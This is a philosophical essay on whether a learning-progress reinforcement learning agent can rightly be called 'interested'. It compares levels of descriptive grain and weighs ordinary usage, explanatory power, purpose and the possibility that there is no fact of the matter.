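How similar a person and an agent seem depends on how much detail we use to describe them. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) think that philosophers have described minds and brains in different amounts of detail. Hilary Putnam argued that very different brains can produce the same mental state, such as hunger in people and octopuses. Bechtel and Mundale reply that Putnam describes hunger coarsely, as something that leads to looking for food, but describes brains finely. If we described hunger in as much detail as the brains, including what each animal eats and how it finds it, human and octopus hunger would differ too.

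It would be just as misleading to describe human interest as "wanting to learn" and then marvel that a mere formula can produce the same thing. The opposite mistake is to describe human interest in rich detail and dismiss the agent as something that "just maximises a number". A fair comparison uses the same amount of detail for both:

| Detail | Interested person | Learning-progress agent |
|---|---|---|
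| Low | Seeks out things to learn from, then moves on | Does the same |
| Medium | One state affects attention, approach, persistence and memory, and fades with mastery | Progress affects approach and some persistence, and fades with mastery |
| High | Judges that the thing is new and understandable, enjoys it, and may become confused or bored | Subtracts a new error from an old one and gradually adjusts a policy |

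The match gets worse as the detail increases, but this isn't inevitable. Weiskopf (2020) argues from research on early vision that different mechanisms in different species can converge on the same functional properties, even without artificially coarse categories. Rupert gives the example of people working out where a sound comes from, partly because their ears are some distance apart. A robot can do the same with two microphones, so a person and a robot can share a specific functional property.

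It can also be unclear whether two descriptions are equally detailed. The Brains Blog's *What is "the grain problem"?* points out that we can easily list finer and finer kinds of vision, such as colour vision and then three-colour vision, but that it is hard to say what the matching list for the brain would be. The same problem arises in comparing people with agents, since a person's judgement that a puzzle is solvable might correspond to the agent's bonus formula, the activity of a network that forecasts progress, or something else.

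### Theories based on people

Researchers who study consciousness in animals and machines face a similar choice. Shevlin (2021), in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*, notes that most scientific theories of consciousness are hard to apply beyond humans, because other systems are unlikely to have exactly the same architecture. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022), a blogger's summary of Shevlin's paper, asks how much of the human workspace another system would need. Many animals may not be conscious if the system needs all of it, including self-awareness and planning, but some ordinary computer networks may be conscious if sharing information widely is enough.

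Shevlin defends a modest approach, in which theories and evidence that doesn't depend on a complete theory correct each other. For interest, we could start with creatures that we are fairly confident can be interested, such as infants and perhaps rats. If we had a theory on which interest always requires a question, and became convinced that rats exploring a maze were interested but couldn't represent questions, we would relax the theory. We would then apply the revised theory to agents, but a theory relaxed to include rats doesn't automatically include agents. We would also have to look for other features that infants and rats share and that agents may lack, such as an immediate effect on what they do next.

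### Choosing by ordinary usage

One way to choose the level of detail is to ask how people use the word. Rupert tests the idea that memory can extend into a notebook with the sentence "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach". It sounds wrong, which suggests that the ordinary concept of memory excludes notebooks. It would be similarly odd to say that a woman was interested in a painting but took in no more of it than of the wall behind it. Yet as far as anyone has shown, a learning-progress agent that goes up to a painting might take in no more of it than of the wall.

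People readily say that a robot vacuum cleaner is interested in a corner, but it is hard to tell whether they mean it literally. Clark and Chalmers don't think usage should decide the matter. They argue that we should use "belief" in a way that includes Otto because this would be more useful in explanations.

Ordinary usage may also be less neutral than it looks, because even its coarse descriptions may start from the human case. Rupert notes that we could have named countless coarse roles, and suggests that people notice only the ones they know from their own minds.

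The way people use the word "interest" doesn't settle clearly whether it applies to a learning-progress agent, because the agent is fairly typical in what it approaches and when it leaves, but unusual in how it attends and remembers.

### Choosing by explanatory power

We could instead choose the description that explains and predicts the most. Calling people interested helps us predict what else will be true of them. For example, if a student found an answer interesting, we can expect the student to be more likely to remember it next week. We can't infer the same about an ordinary learning-progress agent, because a larger bonus for an event doesn't itself strengthen the agent's memory of it. Calling the agent "interested" would therefore encourage a false expectation, which we could avoid by describing the agent with the formula for its bonus.

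By this standard, we should say the agent is drawn to progress, but not that it is interested. That could change if a single signal also controlled what an agent processed most thoroughly and what it replayed. Calling the agent "interested" would then let us predict its memory from its behaviour, as it does in people.

More detail doesn't always make an explanation better. We can explain why students and agents both leave a task they have mastered by saying that they have stopped making progress on it, and a description of dopamine or network weights would add little. The best level of detail therefore depends on what we are trying to explain.

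### Choosing by purpose

Bechtel and Mundale conclude that the right amount of detail depends on why we are making the comparison. An aquarium keeper deciding when to feed an octopus can treat its hunger as the same state as ours, but a scientist studying how animals choose their food cannot.

An engineer who wants a robot to explore a cave without getting stuck in front of dripping water can harmlessly call a learning-progress agent interested in the cave. A publisher who wants to use simulated pupils to find the dull chapters of a textbook needs agents that also read interesting passages more closely and remember them better, so a learning-progress agent wouldn't count as interested for this purpose. Someone who worries that switching off the bonus would take away something the agent enjoys needs to know whether the agent feels anything, and can't find that out by applying the engineer's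 or the publisher's standard.

Once we have settled on a purpose, the facts about the agent determine the answer. But a word used for one purpose can mislead people who have another. If the engineer reports that the agent is "interested", the publisher may wrongly conclude that it will remember what it reads.

Letting our purposes decide is also much less plausible if interest has to be felt. Whether an octopus feels pain presumably doesn't depend on why we are asking, and whether an agent feels interest shouldn't depend on that either.

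### When there is no fact to find

There may be no correct answer to whether a learning-progress agent is interested. The philosopher Birch argues that the same could be true of consciousness, if it is a physical property that we can identify only through investigation and not by analysing the concept. Several properties might always occur together in fully conscious people but be found in very different sets of animals, and our concept of consciousness might not refer to any one of them in particular. For many animals, there would then be no fact about whether they were conscious.

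Interest could be similar. People who are drawn to something they can learn about usually also pay closer attention to it, remember it better and feel absorbed in it, so we have rarely had to decide which of these the word "interest" requires. A learning-progress agent is drawn to what it can learn but, as far as we know, has none of the other features. If nothing in our use of the word or in the science favours one requirement over another, it is neither true nor false that the agent is interested.

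Knowing every detail of how the agent worked wouldn't settle this, because we would still have to decide how to use the word "interest." The uncertainty would be limited to agents that share only some of these features with people. All of these standards would count an agent with every feature as interested and exclude a program that sorts a list and is drawn to nothing.
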